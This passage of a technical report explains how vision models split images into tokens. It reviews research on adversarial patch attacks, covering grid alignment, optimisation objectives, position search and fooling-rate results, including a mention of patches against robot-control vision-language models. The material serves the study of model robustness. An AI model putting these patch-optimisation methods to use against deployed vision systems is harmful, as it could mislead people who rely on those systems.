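# How token size, grid alignment, convolutional stems and windowed attention affect vulnerability to adversarial patches

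## How image classifiers divide an image, and what a patch attack is

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "minivan". The classifiers in this field are neural networks, mostly trained and tested on ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. An adversarial patch is a small region of a picture whose pixels an attacker chooses so that the classifier gives the wrong label. The rest of the picture is unchanged, and a person can still see what it shows. Brown, Mané and colleagues demonstrated this early on with a printed sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). Their network labelled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence, but after they placed the sticker on the table, it gave "toaster" with 99%.

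Some image classifiers slide small overlapping filters across the image, and others cut it into squares and treat each square as a unit. An attack confined to a small square of the image may therefore do more damage to one design than to another.

The word "patch" has two meanings here. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts the image into squares, and called those squares patches. This report calls them cells, and uses "attack patch" for the contiguous region of pixels that the attacker controls. A token is the vector (a list of numbers) that the model computes from one cell and then processes as a unit. The attacker chooses the position and content of the attack patch for each attack, whereas the model's designer fixes the cells once, for every image.

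### The first layers of five models

A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, the usual input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Five common designs turn these numbers into a coarser grid of vectors.

| Model | First layers | Grid afterwards | Pixels behind one grid position | Overlap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7×7 convolution, stride 2; 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 56×56 | 11×11 | 7 columns |
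| ViT or DeiT, token size 16 | linear map of 16×16 cells | 14×14 | 16×16 | none |
| ViT with a convolutional stem | four 3×3 convolutions, stride 2; one 1×1 convolution | 14×14 | 31×31 | 15 columns |
| Swin | linear map of 4×4 cells | 56×56 | 4×4 | none |
| ConvNeXt | 4×4 convolution, stride 4 | 56×56 | 4×4 | none |

ResNet-50, the oldest of them, is a convolutional neural network (CNN) described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). A convolution slides a small window of weights over the image and computes one weighted sum at each stop. ResNet's first window is seven pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time (the stride). Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood, again in steps of two. Since the windows are wider than the steps, neighbouring positions depend on many of the same pixels. Each position on the resulting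 56×56 grid depends on an 11×11 block of pixels, and the next block starts four pixels further along. Because the blocks overlap, no line in the image separates one from the next. A 16×16 attack patch away from the image border reaches six or seven positions in each direction, but completely covers the blocks of only one or two. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) draws the same contrast between ResNets and networks that work on disjoint cells.

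A vision transformer starts with a clean cut. If the image is H pixels high and W wide, and the token size (the side of a cell) is P, the number of tokens is N = HW/P². For a 224×224 image and a token size of 16 this gives 196, in a grid of 14×14. The "16" in a name like ViT-B/16 is the token size, and "B" stands for the Base model. DeiT, which appears in many of the experiments, has the same architecture with a training recipe that works on ImageNet alone. In all these models the embedding formula is

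tokenᵢ = E·xᵢ + pᵢ

where xᵢ holds the 16×16×3 = 768 pixel values of cell i in one column, E is a matrix of learned weights that all cells share, and pᵢ is a learned vector for the cell's position. The model adds one further vector, the class token, which belongs to no cell. It reads the label from the final state of this vector.

Only pixels from cell i enter xᵢ. An attacker who controls that whole cell chooses all 768 pixel values used to compute its token, and affects no other token at this first step. Whether an attack patch covers a whole cell depends on where it falls on the token grid, the fixed division of the image into cells. The grid offset is the distance in pixels, across and down, between the attack patch's corner and the nearest grid lines. An attack patch with an offset of zero is aligned. In a ViT-B/16, an aligned 16×16 attack patch covers exactly one cell. If the same patch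 is offset by eight pixels in both directions, it covers a quarter of each of four cells.

Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, call a first layer of this kind a patchify stem and point out that it is itself a convolution, with a stride equal to the width of its window, so the windows meet without overlapping. To make training easier, they replace it with a convolutional stem made of small overlapping convolutions. In their two smaller models, four 3×3 convolutions with a stride of two shrink the image from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and finally 14 positions a side, and a 1×1 convolution then sets the length of the vectors. The transformer still receives 14×14 tokens, and Xiao and colleagues removed one of its later blocks to keep the amount of computation equal. Each token now depends on a 31×31 block, so a 16×16 attack patch can fill at most 256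 of its 961 pixels. But away from the image border, the attack patch reaches two or three tokens in each direction, whatever its offset.

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) kept the patchify stem but shrank the cells to 4×4 pixels, so each cell supplies 48 numbers and the grid holds 3,136 tokens. Comparing every token with every other would mean nearly ten million pairs, against about 38,000 for the 196 tokens of a ViT. Swin therefore compares tokens only within local windows of 7×7 tokens, or 28×28 pixels, and merges tokens as the network gets deeper. It also drops the position vector pᵢ from the embedding formula and instead adds a learned bias to each comparison of two tokens, based on their relative position.

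In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built ConvNeXt by changing a ResNet step by step to resemble Swin. Its first layer divides the image into 4×4-pixel cells, as Swin's does, and convolutions do all the later mixing. ConvNeXt is therefore a CNN with a token grid, which helps separate the effect of the grid from the effect of attention. In both Swin and ConvNeXt, a 16×16-pixel attack patch aligned with the grid fills sixteen whole cells.

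### Attention as a weighted average

Once a vision transformer has its tokens, it mixes them by self-attention, which replaces each token with a weighted average over the tokens of the previous layer. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, write it in this form:

new xᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ·xⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Zᵢₖ)

Here xᵢ stands for a token, no longer for raw pixels. Zᵢⱼ is a score, the scaled dot product of a "query" vector that the model computes from token i and a "key" vector that it computes from token j. The second expression is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. (The formula simplifies a little. A real model first passes each xⱼ through another learned matrix, and it runs several such averages, or heads, side by side.)

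Suppose that a ViT has its 196 tokens and the class token, and that all the scores for some token i are zero. Each weight is then 1/197, or about 0.5%. Now raise a single score to 6:

weight = e⁶ / (e⁶ + 196) ≈ 403 / 599 ≈ 67%

One token out of 197 now supplies two thirds of the average. An attacker who controls a token influences both its key and its content, and so can affect both how much the token counts in the average and what it adds. In a convolution, by contrast, the weights are the same for every image after training.

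### What the attacker may change

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, set up the patch attack as an optimisation problem with a mask. Let x be the image and m a mask of the same size, with ones inside the attack patch and zeros elsewhere. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙δ

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and δ holds the attacker's pixel values. Inside the mask δ replaces the photograph completely. The attacker then looks for the δ that maximises a loss L(x′, y), a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label y. Gu and colleagues start from random noise, compute the gradient of the loss (the direction in which each pixel value should move to increase it), take a small step that way, and repeat this 10,000 times. Theirs is mainly an untargeted attack, for which any wrong label will do. Karmon and colleagues ran a targeted one, with a loss that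 raises the score of a chosen wrong class and lowers the score of the original class.

A patch attack can change a pixel by any amount within the valid range, from black to full brightness. Karmon and colleagues also tried removing that limit, allowing values outside the range an image file can store. They compared this to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye.

Attacks with whole-image noise work under the opposite restriction. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, maximise the same kind of loss over all the pixels at once, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no single value may move by more than ε. A common choice of ε on ImageNet is 4/255. All 150,528 numbers may then change, each by less than 2% of the full range. A 16×16 attack patch has only 768 numbers to work with, but each can take any value. Its share of the image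 is

(16×16) / (224×224) = 256 / 50,176 ≈ 0.51%

or exactly one cell in 196. The attack patches in *LaVAN* were larger, at 42×42 pixels in a 299×299 image, or about 2%.

A patch attack can still be easy or hard for the attacker, depending on what the attack patch has to achieve. The easiest task is to fool one model on one known photograph. An attack patch made this way is fragile: Karmon and colleagues found that shifting theirs by a single pixel brought back the original label. A universal patch has to work on many images, usually at many positions, including images that played no part in making it. Brown and colleagues state the objective as an average over random draws:

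p̂ = argmaxₚ E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

The operator A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the attack patch p and pastes it into image x at location l. The label that the attacker wants is ŷ. A universal patch needs considerably more area to succeed than a patch made for one image. Gu and colleagues left universal patches out of their study because they rarely succeed at 0.5% of the image.

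Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model it is tested on. In a transferred attack, the attacker optimises on one or more source models and tests the result on a different one. Brown and colleagues trained an attack patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth. *Vision Transformers* (2025) applies attack patches made for CNN-based object detectors to ViT classifiers. Transferred attacks are realistic, but they are poorly suited to comparing architectures. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, adversarial examples do not transfer easily between CNNs and ViTs in either direction. If an attack patch optimised on a ResNet fails against a ViT, the reason may simply be that the two models differ, and an attack made for the ViT could still succeed.

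Some experiments fix the attack patch's position in advance, such as in the top left corner, or draw it at random. Others let the attacker search for the weakest spot, which takes a lot of computation because a 16×16 patch fits into a 224×224 image at 209×209 = 43,681 positions. Croce and Hein search only the 196 positions aligned with the token grid and the 169 centred on the crossings of grid lines. They optimise a patch for 20 steps at each of these 365 positions, continue for another 480 steps at the 20% of each group with the highest loss, and attack the model with the best result.

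### Fooling rate and robust accuracy

Researchers report the outcome of an attack in two ways. The fooling rate is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong after it. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. A low fooling rate and a high robust accuracy both indicate a robust model, but the two don't generally add up to 100%, because the fooling rate leaves out images the model got wrong before the attack.

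If model A classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack and model B classifies 700, an attack that fools each model on half of the images it had right has a fooling rate of 50% on both. Their robust accuracies, however, are 40% and 35%. For a single model, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times (1 − fooling rate), provided that images the model misclassified before the attack still count as wrong after it.

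The definition that Gu and colleagues use rules out even this conversion. They count only the P images that both models in a comparison classify correctly, and divide the number of successful attacks, Q, by P. This is fair to both models, since they are tested on the same images. But suppose that, out of 1,000 images, A and B both classify 650 correctly, and the attack fools A on 325 of those. A also classified another 150 images correctly, but the test left them out. Depending on how many of these A would still classify correctly under attack, its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 32.5% to 47.5%.

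The way the patch's position is chosen can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has 49 weak positions out of 196 on every image, while model B has none on half of the images and 196 on the other half. If the position is drawn at random, the average fooling rate is 25% for A and 50% for B, so A looks safer. If the attacker searches over positions, they fool A on every image but B on only half. Real models will be less extreme, but a fooling rate averaged over positions and robust accuracy under a search still measure different things.

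### The puzzle

In 2021 two groups published seemingly conflicting findings. Shao and colleagues reported that vision transformers were more robust than CNNs to whole-image noise attacks. Gu and colleagues compared DeiT models with ResNets of similar size and identical training, and reported that the transformers were more vulnerable to patch attacks.

Both findings could be true. Bounded noise can make only small changes across the image, while a patch can make an unlimited change to a single token. However, some of the difference may come from training rather than architecture, because Shao and colleagues used publicly available models trained in different ways, some on much larger datasets than others. *In Transformer We Trust?* notes that early claims of transformer robustness often compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller CNNs. The patch result also does not hold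 under every attack. In the patch tests of *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny were much harder to fool than the convolutional networks.

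## Attack patches on and off the token grid

In their main experiments, Gu and colleagues placed each attack patch exactly over a cell of the transformer's token grid. Someone who puts a printed sticker on a table cannot control where the grid lines will fall. Some of the weakness that Gu and colleagues found in transformers may therefore come from aligning the patch with the grid.

Alignment could matter in three ways. A finished patch might stop working when moved off the grid. A patch optimised off the grid from the start might be weaker than an aligned one. And aligned patches might drive the loss higher without fooling the model on any more images.

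### How a shift changes the tokens

Take a 16×16 attack patch and a model with a token size of 16, such as ViT-B/16 or DeiT. If the grid offset is a pixels across and b pixels down, each at most 8, the attack patch touches up to four cells. They receive

(16 − a)(16 − b), a(16 − b), (16 − a)b and ab

of its 256 pixels. With an offset of zero, one cell gets all 256 and the attacker owns its token outright. A move of one pixel to the side gives 240 pixels to one cell and 16 to its neighbour. A move of one pixel in both directions gives 225, 15, 15 and 1. When the attack patch is centred on a crossing of grid lines, each of the four cells gets 64.

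Only 196 of the 43,681 possible patch positions, or about one in 223, align exactly with the token grid. Averaged over all positions, the cell with the largest share of the patch contains about 144 of the patch's 256 pixels, or 56%.

Going by these counts, a shift of one pixel should hardly matter, since the attacker still controls 94% of one cell. The embedding formula shows why it matters a great deal. Write the attack patch's pixel values as one column δ. When the attack patch covers cell i exactly, the model computes

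tokenᵢ = E·δ + pᵢ

Now move it by exactly 16 pixels, so that it covers the neighbouring cell j:

tokenⱼ = E·δ + pⱼ

Dosovitskiy and colleagues' design uses the same matrix E for every cell, so E·δ is the same in both places. The two tokens differ only by pⱼ − pᵢ, the difference between their learned position vectors, which depends on neither the attack patch nor the photograph.

A move of one pixel to the right has a different result. Cell i takes back one column of the photograph at its left edge, and the 15 columns of the attack patch that remain in the cell each sit one place further right:

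tokenᵢ = E·(Sδ + r) + pᵢ

Here S shifts every column of pixels one place to the right and drops the last one, and r holds the 16 photograph pixels that reappear. The matrix E has separate weights for each pixel position in the cell. After the shift, each of the attacker's remaining values is therefore multiplied by the weights that previously applied to its right-hand neighbour, so E·Sδ can be very different from E·δ.

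In a simple one-dimensional example, a cell has four pixels and the model computes a single number from them, using the weights (1, −1, 1, −1). The photograph is a uniform grey of 0.5, and the attack patch is (1, 0, 1, 0).

- Without an attack, the cell gives 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.
- With the attack patch aligned, it gives 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2.
- After a shift of one pixel, the cell holds (0.5, 1, 0, 1) and gives 0.5 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −1.5. The next cell holds (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and gives −0.5.
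- After a shift of four pixels, the next cell gives 2.

The sign flips here because both the weights and the attack patch alternate from pixel to pixel. If both varied smoothly, a one-pixel shift would change little. But the optimisation does not push attack patches towards smoothness. Gu and colleagues started from random noise and could not recognise any object in the patches they made for a single image and position.

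Even moving the patch by exactly 16 pixels changes more than the position vector. It also uncovers the photograph in the old cell and covers it in the new one, so self-attention averages the attacked token with a slightly different set of other tokens. According to the formula, a finished attack patch should therefore regain some of its effect at multiples of 16 pixels, but not necessarily all of it.

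### Transformers and ResNets with the same training

Gu and colleagues first had to account for differences in training, because they had found that two normalisation techniques could greatly change a network's vulnerability. Weight standardisation rescales the weights of each filter, and group normalisation rescales a layer's outputs in groups. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, using both techniques raised the fooling rate of a patch attack from 35.9% to 71.1%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 93.4% to 93.8%. BiT, a family of pretrained ResNets, uses both techniques, while ViT and DeiT use neither. Comparing a BiT model with a ViT would therefore not separate the effect of architecture from that of normalisation.

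They therefore trained two pairs of models on ImageNet, all with the DeiT recipe. The first pair is DeiT-small, with 22 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 79.9%, and ResNet-50, with 25 million and 78.8%. The second is DeiT-tiny, with 5 million and 72.2%, and ResNet-18, with 12 million and 69.4%. The second pair is less well matched in size, but its transformer is smaller and more accurate than its ResNet.

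The attack replaced one to four cells with optimised pixels. The fooling rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 100 |

Attacking one cell fools DeiT-small on 61.5% of images, slightly more often than attacking two cells fools ResNet-50. If two attack patches worked independently, they would fool DeiT-small on 85% of images, but the observed rate is 95.4%. For ResNet-50, the same calculation gives 52%, and the observed rate is 59.3%. Attack patches optimised together therefore seem to reinforce one another in both architectures.

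DeiT-small remained more vulnerable than ResNet-50 when Gu and colleagues varied the attack. With a randomly chosen wrong class as the target, attacking one cell fooled DeiT-small on 24.9% of images and ResNet-50 on 7.4%. When they allowed each pixel value to change by only about 3% of its range, the rates fell to 4.1% and 2.9%, so most of the gap depends on letting the attacker choose extreme pixel values. Successful attacks also needed fewer steps on the transformer, with an average minimum of 294 for DeiT-small and 455 for ResNet-50.

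Damage to tokens alone does not explain these numbers, because a transformer can tolerate corruption in a large share of its tokens if the corruption isn't designed to mislead it. In a separate test, Gu and colleagues applied 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to randomly chosen cells at the highest severity. With 96 of the 196 cells corrupted, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%.

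The position of the attacked cell matters more for ResNet-50 than for DeiT-small. The supplement to the conference version, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, gives a fooling rate for each of the 196 cells. DeiT-small has the higher rate in every cell, by at least 14 percentage points. In the four corner cells, the rates average 15% for ResNet-50 and 66% for DeiT-small, while in the four central cells they average 42% and 73%. Attacking only a corner therefore produces a much larger gap between the models than attacking the centre.

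Gu and colleagues found that ResNet-18 was easier to fool with a patch in the centre of an image than in a corner, even on images selected for having objects in the corners. They ran this test because most ImageNet photographs have their main object in the middle, which might have explained the difference. On the selected images, patches fooled ResNet-18 about 56% of the time in the four central cells and 40% in the corners. They suggest that central pixels influence more of a ResNet's units. On images with centred objects, DeiT-tiny was about as easy to fool through a corner (75%) as through the centre (78%).

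The maps average 30.6% and 61.5% over all cells, which match the headline one-cell rates in the table above. Those rates therefore describe an attack at an average aligned position, not at the weakest one.

### Moving a finished attack patch

Matching the training still left one asymmetry, because every attack patch sat exactly on DeiT's token grid, and these positions have no special meaning for a ResNet. Gu and colleagues therefore moved finished attack patches without optimising them further and measured how often they still fooled the same model. The results, in per cent, are below.

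| Shift in pixels | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| (1, 0) | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 2.30 |
| (1, 1) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 2.11 |
| (0, 16) | 0.31 | 8.43 | 0.46 | 29.15 |
| (16, 0) | 0.18 | 8.13 | 0.49 | 28.37 |
| (16, 16) | 0.35 | 4.97 | 0.49 | 21.23 |
| (0, 32) | 0.48 | 4.26 | 0.56 | 18.19 |
| (32, 0) | 0.40 | 3.88 | 0.68 | 17.32 |

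Almost all attack patches fail on all four models after a shift of one pixel. The token grid does not explain this, because the ResNets have no such grid and their attack patches fail even more completely. The one-pixel failure in *LaVAN* also happened on a convolutional network, Inception v3. Karmon and colleagues could move an attack patch to another photograph only if they moved a border of the original photograph along with it. An attack patch made for one image and one position depends on its exact surroundings, whatever the architecture.

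The grid does explain the results for a 16-pixel shift. Compared with a one-pixel shift, the rate rises about thirtyfold for DeiT-small and elevenfold for DeiT-tiny, while both ResNets stay below 0.7%. The embedding formula predicts this recovery. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacked token can still draw the model's attention as long as it reaches the model intact.

The paper describes the shifted patches as still highly effective, which seems too strong for DeiT-small. If the percentages are shares of all attacked images, as the fooling rates are, the patches fool DeiT-small on 61.5% of images in their original cell and 8.4% in the next one, a drop of about six-sevenths. For DeiT-tiny, the shifted patches keep nearly half of their original 63.3% success rate. Success rates also fall with distance. For DeiT-small, a 32-pixel shift gives roughly half the rate of a 16-pixel shift. This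 would make sense if cells further apart have less similar position vectors, or if the attack patch relies partly on the surrounding part of the photograph, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Gu and colleagues repeated the shifts with larger attack patches of 112×112 pixels, which cover 49 cells, or a quarter of the image. After a shift of four pixels to one side, about 5% of the attacks still worked on DeiT-small and about 6% on ResNet-50. After 16 pixels, the figure was about 35% for DeiT-small but stayed at 6 to 7% for ResNet-50. After 64 pixels, it was still 18 to 22% for DeiT-small. A four-pixel shift leaves most of the patch over the same part of the image, whereas a 64-pixel shift moves it by more than half its width. The longer shift weakened the attack on DeiT-small much less because it kept the patch aligned with the grid.

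A ResNet also has a grid. ResNet-50 halves its resolution five times, from 224 positions a side to 7, so a shift of 32 pixels moves a pattern by exactly one position on the final grid. In principle, an attack patch should therefore regain its effect at that shift. The shift table may show a faint trace of this, with ResNet-50 going from 0.06% at one pixel to 0.4 or 0.5% at 32. The effect is probably so small because the ResNet's overlapping filters mix the attack patch with the neighbouring photograph from the first layer on, so no position depends on the attack patch alone for long.

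### Optimising the attack patch off the grid

An attacker who knows a patch's offset from the token grid can optimise for it, so the shift experiment does not show that transformers are vulnerable only to aligned patches. In the formula for the shifted token, the attacker looks for a δ that makes E·(Sδ + r) harmful, and E·δ need not be harmful as well. Mingzhen Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, wrote that earlier attacks on transformers all relied on perfect alignment, and set out to remove this requirement with a universal patch.

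Gu and colleagues tested this by placing a token-sized attack patch at a random position in the image and running the attack there. The fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% with aligned patches to 47.9%, a drop of a little over a fifth. Only about one in 223 random positions is aligned with the grid, so 47.9% is effectively the rate for off-grid patches. This drop is moderate compared with the near-total failure of finished patches shifted by one pixel.

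Gu and colleagues add that DeiT remained more vulnerable than ResNet under this attack, but they don't give ResNet's rate. If that rate stayed near 30.6%, which seems reasonable for a network without a token grid, the gap between the models shrank from about 31 percentage points to about 17. Alignment would then account for a bit less than half of the difference between DeiT-small and ResNet-50, and something else, such as self-attention, would account for the rest.

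A possible reason that an off-grid patch loses strength is that it doesn't fully control any token. The attacker still chooses 768 numbers, but every token that contains some of them also contains pixels from the original image. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that this matters. It tested attack patches of different sizes in the top left corner of the image, each within a single cell. On DeiT-B, robust accuracy was 13.1% with a patch that filled the cell, 39.2% with a 12×12-pixel patch, and 65.3% with an 8×8 patch, which covers a quarter of the cell. The 12×12 patch has 144 pixels, about as many as the most-covered token gets on average from a randomly placed full-sized patch.

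These smaller patches understate the damage an off-grid 16×16 patch can do, because its remaining pixels fall in neighbouring tokens, where they can also do damage. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a related conclusion in *Patch-Fool* by limiting how many pixels within a cell the attacker could change, and how strongly. Both limits strongly affected whether DeiTs or ResNets were more robust. The transformers did worst when the attacker could change the whole cell without restriction.

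It is unclear in advance whether an attacker should cover all of one token or parts of several. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) tested attacks of a few pixels on a different kind of model, one that combines images and text. Most of the models with a ViT as image encoder were easier to fool with scattered pixels, which can reach many tokens at once, than with a compact square. Among shapes whose pixels had to touch, however, the square worked best, which the paper attributes to its changing more of the information in a single token. A patch attacker can't scatter pixels, so the comparison among connected shapes is more relevant, and it favours concentrating the attack on one token. However, these attacks were far smaller than a 16×16 patch.

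### Searching for the best position

Croce and Hein made the most direct comparison of aligned and unaligned patches in 2022. Their greedy search covered 196 aligned positions and 169 grid crossings, which are the positions farthest from alignment. The search takes about 42,000 gradient steps per image, whereas Gu and colleagues had used 10,000 on a single fixed position.

They attacked three models on 1,000 images each: DeiT-S (the same architecture as DeiT-small), XCiT-S and ResNet-50. XCiT-S is a transformer that includes convolutional layers and whose attention compares feature channels instead of tokens. For ResNet-50, they used the DeiT grid only to choose patch positions. They tested each architecture with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which uses images already altered by an attack, in this case with whole-image noise of up to 4/255. The robust accuracies, in per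 cent, were as follows.

| Model | Training | Aligned patches | Patches on crossings | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XCiT-S | ordinary | 6.7 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | under 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| DeiT-S | adversarial | 24.7 | 22.5 | 21.4 |
| XCiT-S | adversarial | 20.4 | 20.1 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 15.3 | 17.4 | 14.5 |

With ordinary training, DeiT-S gave no correct answers out of 1,000 under either kind of patch. An attacker who has enough computation and can choose the patch's position doesn't need to align it with the grid. This is compatible with the 13.6-point difference that Gu and colleagues measured, because a patch on a crossing could be weaker at an average position and still succeed at the best of 169. At 0% accuracy, though, the test can't detect any difference between the two kinds of patch.

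Enough images survived the attacks on XCiT-S for a difference to show, and patches on crossings were more effective than aligned ones. The last column of the table allows a more exact count. Of the 1,000 images, 67 survived the aligned patches, 49 survived those on crossings and 41 survived both. So 26 images succumbed only to patches on crossings and 8 only to aligned ones, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It may be related to the model's convolutional layers.

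The result for XCiT-S is weak evidence about tokens, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which has no 16-pixel token grid, shows an equally large difference in the opposite direction. By the same count, 29 images fell only to aligned patches and 8 fell only to patches on crossings. The two sets of positions also differ in other respects. Aligned patches can touch the edge of the image, while those on crossings stay at least eight pixels away from it. There are 27 more aligned positions to choose from, and the two sets cover slightly different parts of the object. Differences of about two percentage points can evidently arise for such reasons.

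Croce and Hein see no clear trend for adversarially trained models. Patches on crossings were more effective on DeiT-S, aligned ones were more effective on ResNet-50, and the two were nearly equal on XCiT-S. In their introduction, however, they recommend covering several tokens instead of one on networks that work with disjoint cells. Among normally trained models, only the XCiT-S result supports that advice, since the two placements tied on DeiT-S. They did not test offsets between zero and eight pixels, so an intermediate position might work even better.

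### When a higher loss fools no more images

Croce and Hein also ran 100 attack steps at each of the 365 positions and recorded the margin loss, which is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The attack succeeds when the margin loss is above zero. On DeiT-S with ordinary training, aligned patches reached much higher values than patches on crossings. On ResNet-50 and XCiT-S, there was no particular difference between the two.

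This is consistent with the tie at 0%, because any positive margin fools the model. If aligned patches reach a margin of 12 on some image and patches on crossings reach 3, both attacks succeed. The attacker can also choose the position, so even if the loss at crossings is low on average, one crossing with a loss above zero is enough. The high average loss shows that aligned patches have more margin than they need on DeiT-S. This could matter to an attacker with few steps, a smaller patch or no choice of position, and it fits with the drop from 61.5% to 47.9% under random placement.

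On the adversarially trained models, the loss depended more on what the photograph showed. It was highest where the attack patch covered features typical of the object's class, and on DeiT-S it was no longer markedly higher at aligned positions. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) later used a segmentation model, which marks the objects in an image, to decide where to place the attack patch. Averaged over four architectures trained on ImageNet, this raised the success rate by 8 percentage points over random placement and by 13 over four fixed positions. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the success rate was 39%, against 31 to 36% for the alternatives. The only direct comparisons of aligned and off-grid patches still seem to be those from 2021 and 2022.

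Attack strength has changed the results at least as much as the offset has. Fu and colleagues attacked one aligned cell for 250 steps. They chose the cell that received the most attention from the other tokens in the fifth layer, and added a loss term to increase that attention. Croce and Hein cite the resulting robust accuracies as 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24% for ResNet-50, a gap of nearly 18 points. Croce and Hein's own search reduced the two models to 0% and 1.2%, although on a different set of test images.

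Attack patches at a fixed position gave a similar result. Lovisotto and colleagues put a 16×16 patch in the top left corner, aligned with the token grid, and attacked 1,000 images with increasingly strong methods. DeiT-B classified 82.0% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% under a random search without gradients and to 36.0% under 250 ordinary gradient steps. Adding momentum, which averages the direction over successive steps, lowered it to 16.8%.

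Lovisotto and colleagues found that, in trained transformers, the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the content of the tokens. An ordinary attack therefore makes little use of the attention weights. As a final improvement, they added a loss term that directly raises the pre-softmax scores Zᵢⱼ between the class token and the attacked token. DeiT-B's robust accuracy then fell to 13.1%.

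Croce and Hein brought this figure to 0% by attacking the same model in the same corner with the margin loss and a gradient method that adapts its step size, which shows that the small remainder was not real robustness at a fixed position. They needed no special term for attention. The grid offset was zero throughout, so the whole decline from 57.3% to 0% came from better optimisation.

Placing the patch in the corner also exaggerates the contrast with ResNets, as expected from the position maps. Using an attack with momentum, Lovisotto and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 49.0% for ResNet-50 with the patch in the corner and 31.1% with it in the centre. DeiT-B had 13.1% and 11.7% under the strongest attack on it, so the gap between the models was 36 points in the corner and 19 in the centre. Croce and Hein give no corner result for ResNet-50 under their stronger attack. Their search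 reduced its robust accuracy to 1.2%, but the search could also place the patch in the centre of the image, where ResNets are weakest.

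## Universal patches placed at any position

Croce and Hein's position search requires an attacker who has the finished photograph and can edit its pixels. Someone who prints a sticker has neither the photograph nor a way to edit it. The camera's position determines where the sticker appears in the picture, and cropping and resizing the picture to 224×224 pixels moves it again. If those 224 pixels span a 60-degree field of view, turning the camera by about 0.3 degrees moves a sticker near the centre of the image by one pixel, which is enough to ruin a patch optimised for a single image and position.

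With a token size of 16, there are 16×16 = 256 possible whole-pixel offsets, and only one of them is aligned. (The share of aligned positions in the previous section, one in 223, is slightly higher because the first and last possible positions in each row both fall on grid lines.)

Resizing also changes the scale. If the sticker appears at 90% of its planned size, a pattern designed for 16-pixel cells repeats every 14.4 pixels and shifts by 1.6 pixels against the grid with each cell, so aligning one corner no longer aligns the rest. For example, *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), which attacks models that control robots from camera images, pastes a 50×50 attack patch into a 224-pixel image and then enlarges the image to 336 pixels for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. If the cells are 14 pixels wide, as they are in LLaVA-1.5,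 the attack patch's corner lands on a grid corner only when both its original coordinates are multiples of 28, which is true of one offset in 784.

### Averaging the loss over offsets

An attacker who can't choose the offset has to find pixel values that work at all of them. The objective that Brown and colleagues proposed already does this, because it averages over locations. Each location is a cell plus an offset within that cell, so drawing locations uniformly also draws offsets almost uniformly. For a token size of 16, the loss at one known offset is replaced by

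L̄(δ) = (1/256) Σₐ Σᵦ L(δ; a, b), with a and b running from 0 to 15

where L(δ; a, b) is the average loss over photographs and cells when the grid offset is a pixels across and b pixels down. Attackers don't compute all 256 terms at every step. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs*, for example, draws one random position, uses it for a batch of four images, and draws a new one for the next batch.

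Averaging over offsets limits which patterns can succeed, because a change that raises the loss at one offset may lower it at the next. The four-pixel cell in the earlier example has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1). Suppose the attacker wants the cell's weighted sum to be high and uses the seven-pixel patch (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), which is long enough to fill a whole cell at any offset.

- At offsets 0 and 2, the filled cell contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and gives 2.
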